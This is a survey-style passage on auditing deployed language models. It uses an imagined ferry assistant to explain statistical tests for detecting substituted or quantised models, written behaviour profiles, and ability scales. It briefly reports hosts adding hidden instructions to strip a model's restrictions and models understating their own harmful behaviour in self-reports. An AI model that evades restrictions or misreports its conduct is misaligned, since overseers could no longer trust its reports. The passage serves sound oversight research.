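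The score doesn't show how often the classifier intervened. Opus 4.8 scores 45.3% on the same benchmark, so if it had taken over a random selection of tasks from start to finish, it would have needed to take about half of them to lower the average by 10 points. If every flagged task had simply failed, flagging about 15% would have been enough. Someone studying what the weights can do needs the logs, but a software company choosing a product can use the 54.8% without them, as long as its own requests resemble Mercor's.

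Logs help only if the safeguard leaves a trace in them. A hidden limit could lower a benchmark score without evaluators being able to tell it from a weakness in the model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic retreated from such limits after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### Checking which model a service runs

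Customers may not know which weights they are using. Many hosting companies rent out models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer digits and gives slightly different answers. Suppose Tern's model has published weights and the ferry company pays a host to run it.

The simplest ways to check which model is running work badly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several models to identify themselves. The models usually gave their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or quantisation were right. An assistant told to call itself Tern may not even give its family and developer. Comparing answers word for word also fails, even when the software always picks the most likely token. When Cai and colleagues put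 100 questions to two models, no answer from the hosts they tried exactly matched the answer from a local copy, probably because the hardware and software differed. Benchmark scores are a poor check too, because they barely change when a model is quantised. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 78.17% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%.

Researchers therefore compare whole distributions of answers. They assume that the host runs the named model and calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observe. They flag the host if this probability, called the p-value, falls below a limit, often 5%. A test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags a host that runs the right model, and its power is how often it flags one that doesn't.

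*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapted an established two-sample test to language models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to ask each question only once. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addressed the differences among honest hosts. All three tests need only text from the host.

| Test | What else the tester needs | Requests to the host | False alarms | Power |
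|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Answers from a trusted copy, or earlier answers from the same service | 250, as 10 answers to each of 25 prompts | 5% by design | Median of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions |
| Rank-based uniformity test | A trusted copy whose token probabilities the tester can read | 100, each with a different prompt | 5% by design, and 6% to 9% for the same model on another type of processor | Average of 39% to 64% against 4-bit versions, over all possible shares of substituted answers |
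| API-TAIL | A trusted copy whose token probabilities the tester can read | 200, each with a different prompt | At most 6.9% on any of 26 plain endpoints presumed honest | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a tenth of answers from another model |

The tests cannot be ranked by their power figures, because the figures are for different tasks. It is much easier to detect a host that alters every answer than one that replaces a tenth of them.

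### Comparing two samples of answers

The two-sample test uses the fact that answers from one model should resemble each other no matter which computer produced them. The tester puts the same prompts to the host and to the trusted copy several times, with the same settings, and calculates a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the host's sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

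Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If both samples come from the same distribution, D should be close to 0.

Suppose the ferry company asks ten times what a customer can get for a cancelled crossing and sorts the answers by what they offer. These counts are invented.

| Offer | Trusted copy | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 8 | 2 |
| Voucher | 2 | 5 |
| Transfer to staff | 0 | 3 |

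Two answers count as similar here if they make the same offer. The trusted copy's ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 29 are similar (28 pairs of refunds and 1 pair of vouchers). The host's ten answers also form 45 pairs, of which 1 + 10 + 3 = 14 are similar. Pairing each of the trusted copy's answers with each of the host's gives 100 pairs, of which 8 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 0 × 3 = 26 are similar. D is therefore 29/45 + 14/45 − 2 × 26/100, or about 0.436.

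To find the p-value, the company pools all 20 answers and recalculates D for every way of dividing them into two groups of ten. D is at least as large as the original value in 4,492 of the 184,756 possible divisions, so the p-value is about 0.024. The company would flag the host at the 5% level but not at 1%. If the host's counts had been 3, 5 and 2, the p-value would have been about 0.095 and the company would not have flagged it even at 5%. Ten answers to a single question are too few to detect anything but a large difference, so testers use many prompts. They also try a random sample of divisions, because listing them all quickly becomes impossible.

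*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same statistic to agents by counting how often each one chooses each tool in a set of prepared situations. A difference in tool choice can matter more to a customer than a difference in wording. Tern's replies may read the same even if it looks up the booking before answering only half as often as it used to.

Sorting answers into categories takes work, and longer answers rarely match exactly. Gao and colleagues instead compare two answers position by position and count the matching tokens. In their simulations, models continued short passages from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. The test was much less successful at detecting a 16-bit version than coarser ones, but it often detected further training. When a Llama model was trained on computer code for only 42 steps, the test detected the training from the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than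 half the time. A small adjustment for one task can therefore affect a model's answers to unrelated prompts.

Position-by-position comparison can also flag a trivial difference. Zhu and colleagues found that a Hugging Face service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character. The two-sample test flagged the service in 100% of trials, and in about 21% after they restored the space.

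In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one Llama model. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version at the 1% significance level. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia task, its version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

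That distance doesn't prove that Perplexity ran a different model, because the test detects a difference without identifying its cause. Perplexity's answers varied less than those from Meta's weights, which a lower effective temperature could explain. The paper discloses that Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose endpoints all passed. It adds that no provider learned of the research before its publication.

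### Ranking one answer among many

The rank-based uniformity test runs most of its computation on the tester's own computer. For each prompt, the tester requests one answer from the host and generates 100 with the trusted copy, so 100 prompts take 100 paid requests and 10,000 local answers. The prompts can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took most of theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT, and the ferry company could use questions its customers have asked.

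The tester then scores each answer on how unusual its wording is. At each point in an answer, the tester ranks all possible tokens by the probability the trusted copy gives them, with the most likely token ranked 1. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer made up entirely of the most likely tokens scores 0, and less likely tokens raise the score.

Finally, the tester works out where the host's answer falls among the 100 local ones:

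r = (number of local answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 local answers score lower than the host's, 10 score the same and U is 0.5, then r is 0.35. When the host runs the same model in the same way, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If the values bunch near 1, the host's answers contain too many tokens that the trusted copy would rarely choose.

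The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n sorted values of r are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. For 100 prompts, the formula compares the smallest value with 0.005, the next with 0.015 and so on up to 0.995. The tester flags the host if chance would produce an ω² this large less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from an altered model, from none to all, and averaged the new test's power over that range. For 8-bit versions of two models, Gemma and Mistral, the average was 4.9%, no better than flagging 5% of hosts at random. The test detected 4-bit versions more easily, and for all three models in the experiment it did better than the two-sample test with the same number of requests. It did best when a host secretly added instructions meant to remove the model's restrictions,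 averaging 86% to 90%. The weights had not changed in those cases, so this test, too, responds to more than the identity of the model.

### Allowing for differences among honest hosts

Honest hosts may run the same model with different temperatures, exclude unlikely tokens, discourage repetition or add default instructions, often without documenting it. A test that accepts only one local configuration as correct may flag all these hosts. API-TAIL distinguishes changes that affect every answer a little from a substitution that makes a few answers very unusual.

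The test starts from surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy assigns to a token. For each token in the host's answer, the tester subtracts the average surprisal that the trusted copy's probabilities would lead one to expect at that point. The sum of these differences, divided by its standard deviation, gives the answer's score z:

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal)

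If an answer's total surprisal is 12 units above expectation and the standard deviation is 3, z is 4.

The tester calculates the scores for every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and keeps the temperature at which they add up to nearly 0. This removes most of the effect of a host's settings, which shift the whole batch together, but not the effect of an occasional answer from another model. The tester then counts the answers with z above 3. In an ideal bell curve, fewer than one answer in 200 would score that high, but unusual settings can produce more. Mei and colleagues therefore ran the trusted copy in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose limits, between 5 and 8 answers in 200, that each configuration would exceed in at most about 5% of audits. If a host substitutes a tenth of its answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model, and roughly a third to a half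 of those must have z above 3 to trigger an alarm.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on services for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They used short answers with fixed settings and longer ones with each host's defaults. They simulated substitutions by mixing in real answers from other models. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, the method's median power to detect the substitution was 99% across the 16 test settings.

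The three settings in which power fell below 69% all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model that the host claimed to run. On short answers, the test detected this substitution 33% or 42% of the time, depending on who served the older release. On long answers, it detected the substitution 69% of the time when an outside provider served the older release, but never when the developer's own platform did. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted, it detected the version served by the developer only 7% of the time. The test is therefore least reliable when a host has failed to upgrade or has gone back to an older release, which a customer would also easily overlook.

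When Mei and colleagues adapted the two older tests to the same range of legitimate configurations, neither detected a 10% substitution on short answers. They first gave the two-sample test only two answers per prompt, but it also failed in a separate check with ten. They designed the competing method and ran the comparison themselves, so an independent repetition would be useful. The false-alarm figures also depend on the assumption that the 26 endpoints served only the models they named. Mei and colleagues based this assumption on the hosts' documentation and a short check of whether the endpoints applied the temperature setting. If a host was secretly mixing in a close relative of the named model, the study counted a missed substitution as a correct pass.

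### What a passed test leaves open

A passed test means the tester found no significant difference. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's power to detect the substitution the customer fears. A pass on API-TAIL is strong evidence against substitution by a smaller model from another family, but it may be almost no evidence against substitution by the previous release.

A pass also doesn't cover Tern's own instructions, booking lookup or card-number filter, because the company adds these itself and the audit reaches the model without them. API-TAIL tolerates some added instructions, because Mei and colleagues included a default set among their legitimate configurations. But it flagged one endpoint, which documents that it adds instructions of its own, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The ferry company would be wrong to conclude from such a result that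 the host had changed the model.

If a host sends one request in a thousand to another model, an audit of 200 requests has an 82% chance of including no rerouted requests. Filters that act only on certain subjects are especially easy to miss. If a filter responds only to questions about computer security, an audit made up of Wikipedia passages may never trigger it. Testers can choose prompts on the relevant subject, but only if they already suspect the filter.

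When a developer keeps its weights secret, outsiders have no trusted copy of the model, so they cannot use the rank-based test or API-TAIL. They can still use the two-sample test to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. An evaluator who had saved enough answers from a preview could also check whether the released model gave similar ones. These comparisons would reveal a change, but the two samples might match even if the service had never run the model its developer named.

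A cooperative host can offer better evidence. Token probabilities are more sensitive than text to small changes in the weights, but four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned none. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the two-sample and rank-based tests check only whether answers fit the expected distribution. If a host shares its sampling seed, the number that determines the random draws, a tester can check individual answers against those draws. Some processors also have a sealed area that can certify which code and weights are running inside it. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, using this area reduced the text produced per second by 15% for a single request and by less than 3% for 64 at once. These arrangements matter most when a host is dishonest, because Cai and colleagues found no software test that reliably catches a provider determined to evade detection.

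A certificate for the weights covers nothing that the ferry company has built around them. The two-sample test needs only text, so the company could run it on Tern itself, through the website that customers use. It would save answers to a fixed set of questions now and compare them with new answers each month. If the test detected a difference, the cause could be a change to the host's model, the company's own instructions or a filter, and the company would have to undo changes one at a time to find out which.

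## Behavioural profiles written in words

A behavioural profile written in words would describe Tern, whereas a monthly comparison of its answers might show the ferry company only that something has changed. To write a profile, a person or another model reads a sample of a system's answers and summarises them, for example as "applies the refund rules correctly but forgets the exception for pets". But a fluent summary may fit any competent assistant.

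*Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic test of whether such summaries represent a particular model. The researchers had a language model write short reports on other models, then checked whether a reader could use the reports to tell the models apart, whether the reports reflected the models' abilities, and whether people found the reports clear.

### How a model writes a report card

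Each card covers one model and one topic, such as high-school physics. The writer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked from a pool of 40 questions and the tested model's answers to them. The procedure, called PRESS, has five rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Claude reads eight of the answered questions and drafts a new summary.
2. If the new summary and the existing card are short enough together, the software joins them.
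3. If they are too long, Claude merges them into one card, with limits of 768 words and 12 headings.

Yang and colleagues used small batches because a writer that saw all the answers at once tended to produce vague summaries. The finished cards can be quite specific. According to the physics card for Llama 3 70B, the model applies the equations of motion correctly but misidentifies the pairs of forces in Newton's third law.

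In another card, Claude wrote that Llama 3 8B "struggles with combinatorial concepts". On a question Claude had not seen when writing the card, Llama had to count the ways to draw three playing cards of different suits. It answered 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716 instead of 4 × 13³ = 8,788. A reader of the card could have expected this mistake, though the same phrase would probably have described many small models of the time.

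### Matching cards to answers

A matching game tested specificity. Another model, the guesser, received three quiz questions, two models' answers to them, and both models' cards, and had to match each card to the right answers. Random guessing would score 0.5. The nine models form 36 pairs, or 72 when each pair counts in both orders. With 120 quizzes for each ordered pair, every topic had 8,640 samples.

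Yang and colleagues compared the cards with two simpler methods. In one, the guesser saw sample answers from each model, usually four, instead of a card. In the other, a fixed rule matched the higher-scoring quiz to the model with the higher overall score on the topic, and chose at random if the quizzes tied.

| Topic | Cards | Stronger-model rule | Sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
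| High-school physics | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| College mathematics | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| High-school chemistry | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Machine learning | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| High-school world history | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| High-school biology | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Risk: preferring a quick reward to a larger, later one | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Risk: agreeing to become less helpful, harmless or honest | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
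| Chinese grammar | 0.78 | – | 0.82 |

On the seven academic topics, the cards beat the rule by less than 0.02 on average, and in biology they did not beat it at all. The rule had an answer key, while the guesser had to work out for itself which answers were right. Still, the rule needs only one number per model, so these results give little sign that details such as the remark about Newton's third law helped the guesser. The cards also worked better when the two models' scores were further apart. They therefore seem to convey a model's overall strength well, but little else that helps to identify it.

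On the two risk topics, the cards did much better than the rule, so they must have conveyed more than strength. But a few raw answers did better still, scoring 0.90 on one topic and 0.95 on the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.80 for the cards.

Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Models often repeat certain phrases, such as "As an AI language model", which a guesser can recognise from a few examples and which the cards deliberately leave out. To test this, the researchers removed the style from the quiz answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the answers on academic topics, and they deleted the reasoning from the answers on risk topics, leaving only the chosen option. Guesses based on the cards were then more accurate than guesses based on the sample answers, whose accuracy had fallen further.

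The explanation is convincing, but whether style should count depends on the purpose. A customer who suspects a host of substituting another model should keep the raw answers, because a phrase the model often uses is good evidence of which model it is. Someone who wants to know whether a model would agree to become less honest is better off with a description of its choices.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) included style in the profile. GPT-4o compared two models' answers and proposed traits that distinguished them, such as being formal or friendly. Other models then scored new pairs of answers on each trait. In conversations from a public comparison site, these scores correctly predicted which model had written which answer 80% of the time, but which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time. A profile can therefore distinguish systems well and still be a poor guide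 to which one people will like.

### The reader and the label

A card's score in the matching game also depends on who reads it. In a smaller experiment with five models, Llama 3 8B scored between 0.43 and 0.49 as the guesser, no better than chance, while Llama 3.1 405B scored between 0.70 and 0.84 with the same cards. Suárez's account of representation requires a competent and informed user, and the cards were nearly useless to a guesser as weak as Llama 3 8B. Much stronger models are now available, so the 2024 scores are out of date as estimates of what a reader can get from a card.

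The guesser also did better with both models' cards than with only one. In the smaller experiment, with Llama 3 70B as the guesser, accuracy in machine learning was 0.63 with two cards and 0.54 with one. The ferry company would probably have only Tern's profile, and a remark such as "sometimes too cautious" is hard to interpret without another assistant's profile for comparison.

The study's list of tested models pairs the name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with the identifier of the older Claude 3 Sonnet. If the identifier is right, the card with the newer model's name describes the older model, and readers who trust the title will apply the card to the wrong system.

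### Ratings from cards, answers and people

To test faithfulness, Yang and colleagues borrowed the Elo system from chess. Every model starts with a rating of 1,200, and the ratings change after each comparison:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

new rating = old rating + 32 × (actual result − expected result)

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If two models are both rated 1,200, each has an expected result of 0.5, so the winner rises to 1,216 and the loser falls to 1,184.

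Yang and colleagues calculated two sets of ratings for 17 models. For the first, a model won if it answered a question correctly and its opponent did not. For the second, GPT-4o mini read two models' cards and chose the better student. Yang and colleagues plot the R² between the two sets, which is probably the squared correlation coefficient, since they also call it a correlation. The card ratings had a higher R² with the first set than did ratings based on sample answers or the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The cards also needed only two comparisons per pair of models, while the sample answers needed 120.

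This is a narrow test of faithfulness because it checks only whether the cards rank the models correctly, with roughly the right gaps between them. Suppose Tern's profile praises its answers on pets and criticises those on timetables, when the reverse is true. The two errors could cancel out, so that Tern's overall rating is correct even though either statement would mislead anyone who relied on it.

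Yang and colleagues also collected 230 ratings from 18 volunteers, who scored the cards above 4 out of 5 on average for relevance, informativeness and clarity. However, the volunteers saw one question, one answer and an excerpt from a card that a model had chosen as relevant to that question and answer. GPT-4o had written these cards, including those about itself. Nobody had to predict a model's behaviour from a card, so the ratings don't measure how well the cards support such predictions.

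### Predicting behaviour in new cases

A reader who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do. Chan proposed testing this directly in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Someone studies a model's results on one set of tests, predicts its results on another set without running the model, and is then scored on those predictions.

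In Chan's main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a high-risk model. The regulator designs new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs. It describes each test to the developer's staff, who are in a monitored room where they cannot run the model, and asks them whether the model will succeed. If their predictions are little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt their claims about safety and could require more tests or block the release.

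Chance may be a poor standard for judging predictions, because someone who always predicts success will be right 90% of the time about a model that passes 90% of its tests. Chan suggests a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. He also notes that underestimating a dangerous ability does more harm than overestimating it, but that penalising underestimates more heavily would encourage developers to exaggerate. One remedy would be to grade the developers' reasoning as well as their predictions.

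Chan's own main doubt is that a developer could run more tests instead. The ferry company's customers and a court cannot run the system, so the case for a prediction test is stronger when a profile has to serve people like them.

A sentence helps with prediction only if a reader can apply it to a new case. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". A reader with an accurate description of this policy can predict exactly which harmless questions the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer. One of the report cards describes a model as having "unwavering commitment to its ethical principles", but the reader has to guess how the model interprets those principles.

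### What people can predict

The instructions given to an assistant are also a description of it, and people draw useful but biased conclusions from them. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants predicted a chatbot's traits from its instructions. Their predictions of empathy correlated with the measured values at r = 0.683, but participants misjudged how strong the traits would be and underestimated sycophancy. The measured values came from activity inside the network, so they are also a stand-in for what the chatbot would write. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), participants' predictions from the instructions got worse after they talked to the chatbot for ten minutes.

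Explanations seem to increase people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. When participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That gain, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, is small enough to be due to chance. A well-written profile of Tern might likewise make a ferry company's staff surer of their predictions without making them right more often.

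### What models can predict

Models sometimes get more out of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict 60% of Tern's decisions without a profile and 70% with one, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%.

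Mayne and colleagues had 18 models make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's decision about a similar case that differed in at most two features. Seeing the model's explanation of its first decision improved these predictions, with gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations by unrelated models that had reached the same decision helped nearly as much, and the model's own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

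Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These gains may be limited to structured decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts. The original versions of both models studied gave explanations that helped none of the five predictors, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the models gave explanations that helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate. Customers' messages to Tern are also open-ended. A profile has a harder task than an explanation, too, because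 it has to cover a wide range of situations instead of small variations on a single case.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came closer to testing a whole profile. They measured 12 model configurations on nine evaluations, each divided into situations. One evaluation recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each school subject. A predictor estimated these rates, and its score was the correlation r between its estimates and the measured rates.

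| Source of the prediction | Average r |
|---|---|
| The model's description of its own behaviour | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) with the same results | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

A model's description of itself is therefore almost worthless as a profile. It is also biased in the model's favour, since models reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". The outside analyst did better, but an r of 0.28 corresponds to an r² of only about 0.08. Someone who knew only how other models behaved would have predicted the target's behaviour much better.

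It is hardest for the analyst to do well in that comparison when models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the predictable variation in ability across school subjects was specific to individual models, so a profile could add very little there. The share was about 97% in tests of whether agents keep to a policy, which are the closest to Tern's work with refund rules. A good profile would have been most valuable in these tests, but the analyst scored only −0.12 and 0.22 on the two of them.

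### Checking that the reader used the profile

A model may predict well without using the profile it is given. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of simple text classifiers. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, predictors with no explanation or examples scored above 0.7 because they often made the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed their predictions little. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and another listed words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it, yet both methods produced the same average score.

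Hiding the category names created another loophole. The best-scoring "explanation" then gave the name of each hidden category but no information about how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, using several predictors, and choosing more cases that the system gets wrong.

The ferry company could apply the same precautions to a profile of Tern. One group of readers would get the profile, another would get none, and a third would get the hotel assistant's profile with the name changed. The test cases should include many in which Tern does something a sensible assistant would not. If all three groups predict Tern's behaviour equally well, the readers are relying on what they know about assistants in general.

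Even a profile that passes may fail in conditions its writer never observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that different internal models of the world can produce the same behaviour in one setting and different decisions in another. Suppose every customer who received a refund in Tern's records had both a cancelled crossing and a flexible ticket. Tern may be refunding cancellations, or it may be refunding flexible tickets. The records fit both descriptions equally well, but the descriptions give different predictions for a customer with a cancelled crossing and an inflexible ticket.

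## Behavioural profiles measured on scales

A profile can also consist of numbers, which leave a reader less to interpret than a remark such as "struggles with combinatorial concepts". Usually the number is an average score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. This score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions as well as on the model. Suppose the model inside Tern answers 90% of easy questions correctly and 30% of hard ones. It scores 78% on a benchmark with 80 easy and 20 hard questions, and 42% on one with 20 easy and 80 hard. The gap can be even wider in practice. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on less demanding reasoning tests and below 15% on more demanding ones.

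An average may also mix several abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) found that a set of civil service examination questions meant to measure logical reasoning makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability they rated, so a low score could have many causes. And an average gives the same forecast for every question, but a model that scores 79.8% on a mathematics competition is more likely to solve the easiest problem than the hardest.

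### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues place questions and models on the same scales. They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published a later version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The preprint describes 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand), with written criteria and sample questions for each level.

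Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The first matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question, and the second because ten simple sums give it ten chances to make a mistake without requiring better arithmetic. A separate number gives the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

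As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level, so about one in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The researchers took this rule for the knowledge scales from education statistics and extended it to the other scales. A 4 for attention and a 4 for chemistry are therefore only roughly comparable.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. As a check, five of the researchers made 900 of the ratings themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

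### From answers to abilities

The researchers put the questions to 15 models, six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four from DeepSeek. For each scale they wanted to know how a model's success falls as the demand rises. But a question that needs only simple arithmetic may still be hard because it also needs a doctor's knowledge. At each level of a scale, they therefore used only questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. They then fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

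P(success at demand d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here a is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls around that point. The model's ability on the scale is the area under the curve from 0 upwards, which is almost equal to a for capable models and, unlike a, cannot be negative for weak ones. The 18 abilities together form the model's ability profile.

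For example, Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the questions on the natural sciences correctly, and its ability on that scale was 4.3. If someone added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would remain 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. An ability of 4.3 means that the model would answer about half the questions at level 4.3 correctly, not that it has mastered level 4.

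Unlike many methods from examination research, in which a test taker's estimated ability depends on who else sat the test, this calculation uses fixed scales and no other model's results, so the launch of a competitor cannot change Tern's profile.

The profiles show a pattern that average scores would hide. Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last of these. Some of the strongest models had abilities above 5, where the battery has no separate levels. These values are extrapolations that depend partly on an artificial point the researchers added to every curve, which sets success to zero at level 20 and carries half the weight in the fit.

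### One prediction worked through

Suppose the ferry company has measured three of Tern's abilities and found k = 1.5 for each curve. It wants to know how Tern would handle two refund requests, one from a family of four on a single fare and the other from a group of nine with three different fares, a half-used return ticket and a voucher. All the numbers are invented.

| Scale | Tern's ability | Family: demand | Family: chance from the curve | Group: demand | Group: chance from the curve |
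|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 3.4 | 2 | 89% | 4 | 29% |
| Attention | 4.1 | 2 | 96% | 3 | 84% |
| Everyday knowledge | 4.8 | 1 | Over 99% | 1 | Over 99% |

For the group's arithmetic, Tern's estimated chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(1.5 × 0.6)), or about 0.29. Tern will probably get this refund wrong, and the table suggests that the arithmetic is the reason. The company could give Tern a calculator or send such requests to staff.

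The family's request is less clear because it makes equal demands on arithmetic and attention, but one curve gives 89% and the other 96%, and neither accounts for the combination of demands. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained an assessor for each model. An assessor is a second model that predicts whether the target will succeed on a single question, without running the target.

Their assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a question through a series of tests, such as whether its demand for quantitative reasoning is at least 4, until it reaches a set of similar training questions. The tree's prediction is the share of that set the target answered correctly, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. If there were only four trees and they gave the group's request 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.25, the forest would predict a 30% chance of success.

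### How well assessors predict

Two measures describe the quality of such predictions. The first is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The second, expected calibration error, checks whether the percentages can be taken literally. It sorts the predictions into groups of similar size and compares each group's average prediction with its actual success rate:

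calibration error = Σ (share of questions in the group) × |success rate − average prediction|

Suppose an assessor gives 50 of Tern's requests an 80% chance of success and another 50 a 30% chance, and Tern succeeds on 45 of the first group and 10 of the second. Each group's success rate is 10 percentage points from its prediction, so the calibration error is 0.10. The AUROC is about 0.85. If the assessor had predicted 55% for every request, its calibration error would have been 0, but its AUROC would have been 0.5 because its predictions would not have distinguished likely failures from likely successes. An average benchmark score used as a forecast has the same weakness.

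Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that work from a question's text. One was a random forest that received the average of the question's word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they trained further to predict success. They tested all three on questions from familiar tasks, then on whole tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

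| Questions from | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | Calibration error | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | Calibration error | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings rank questions no better than the trained Llama. However, they give more trustworthy percentages and need 4 seconds of training instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. Their main advantage is on new benchmarks, where the assessor based on word embeddings does slightly worse than guessing.

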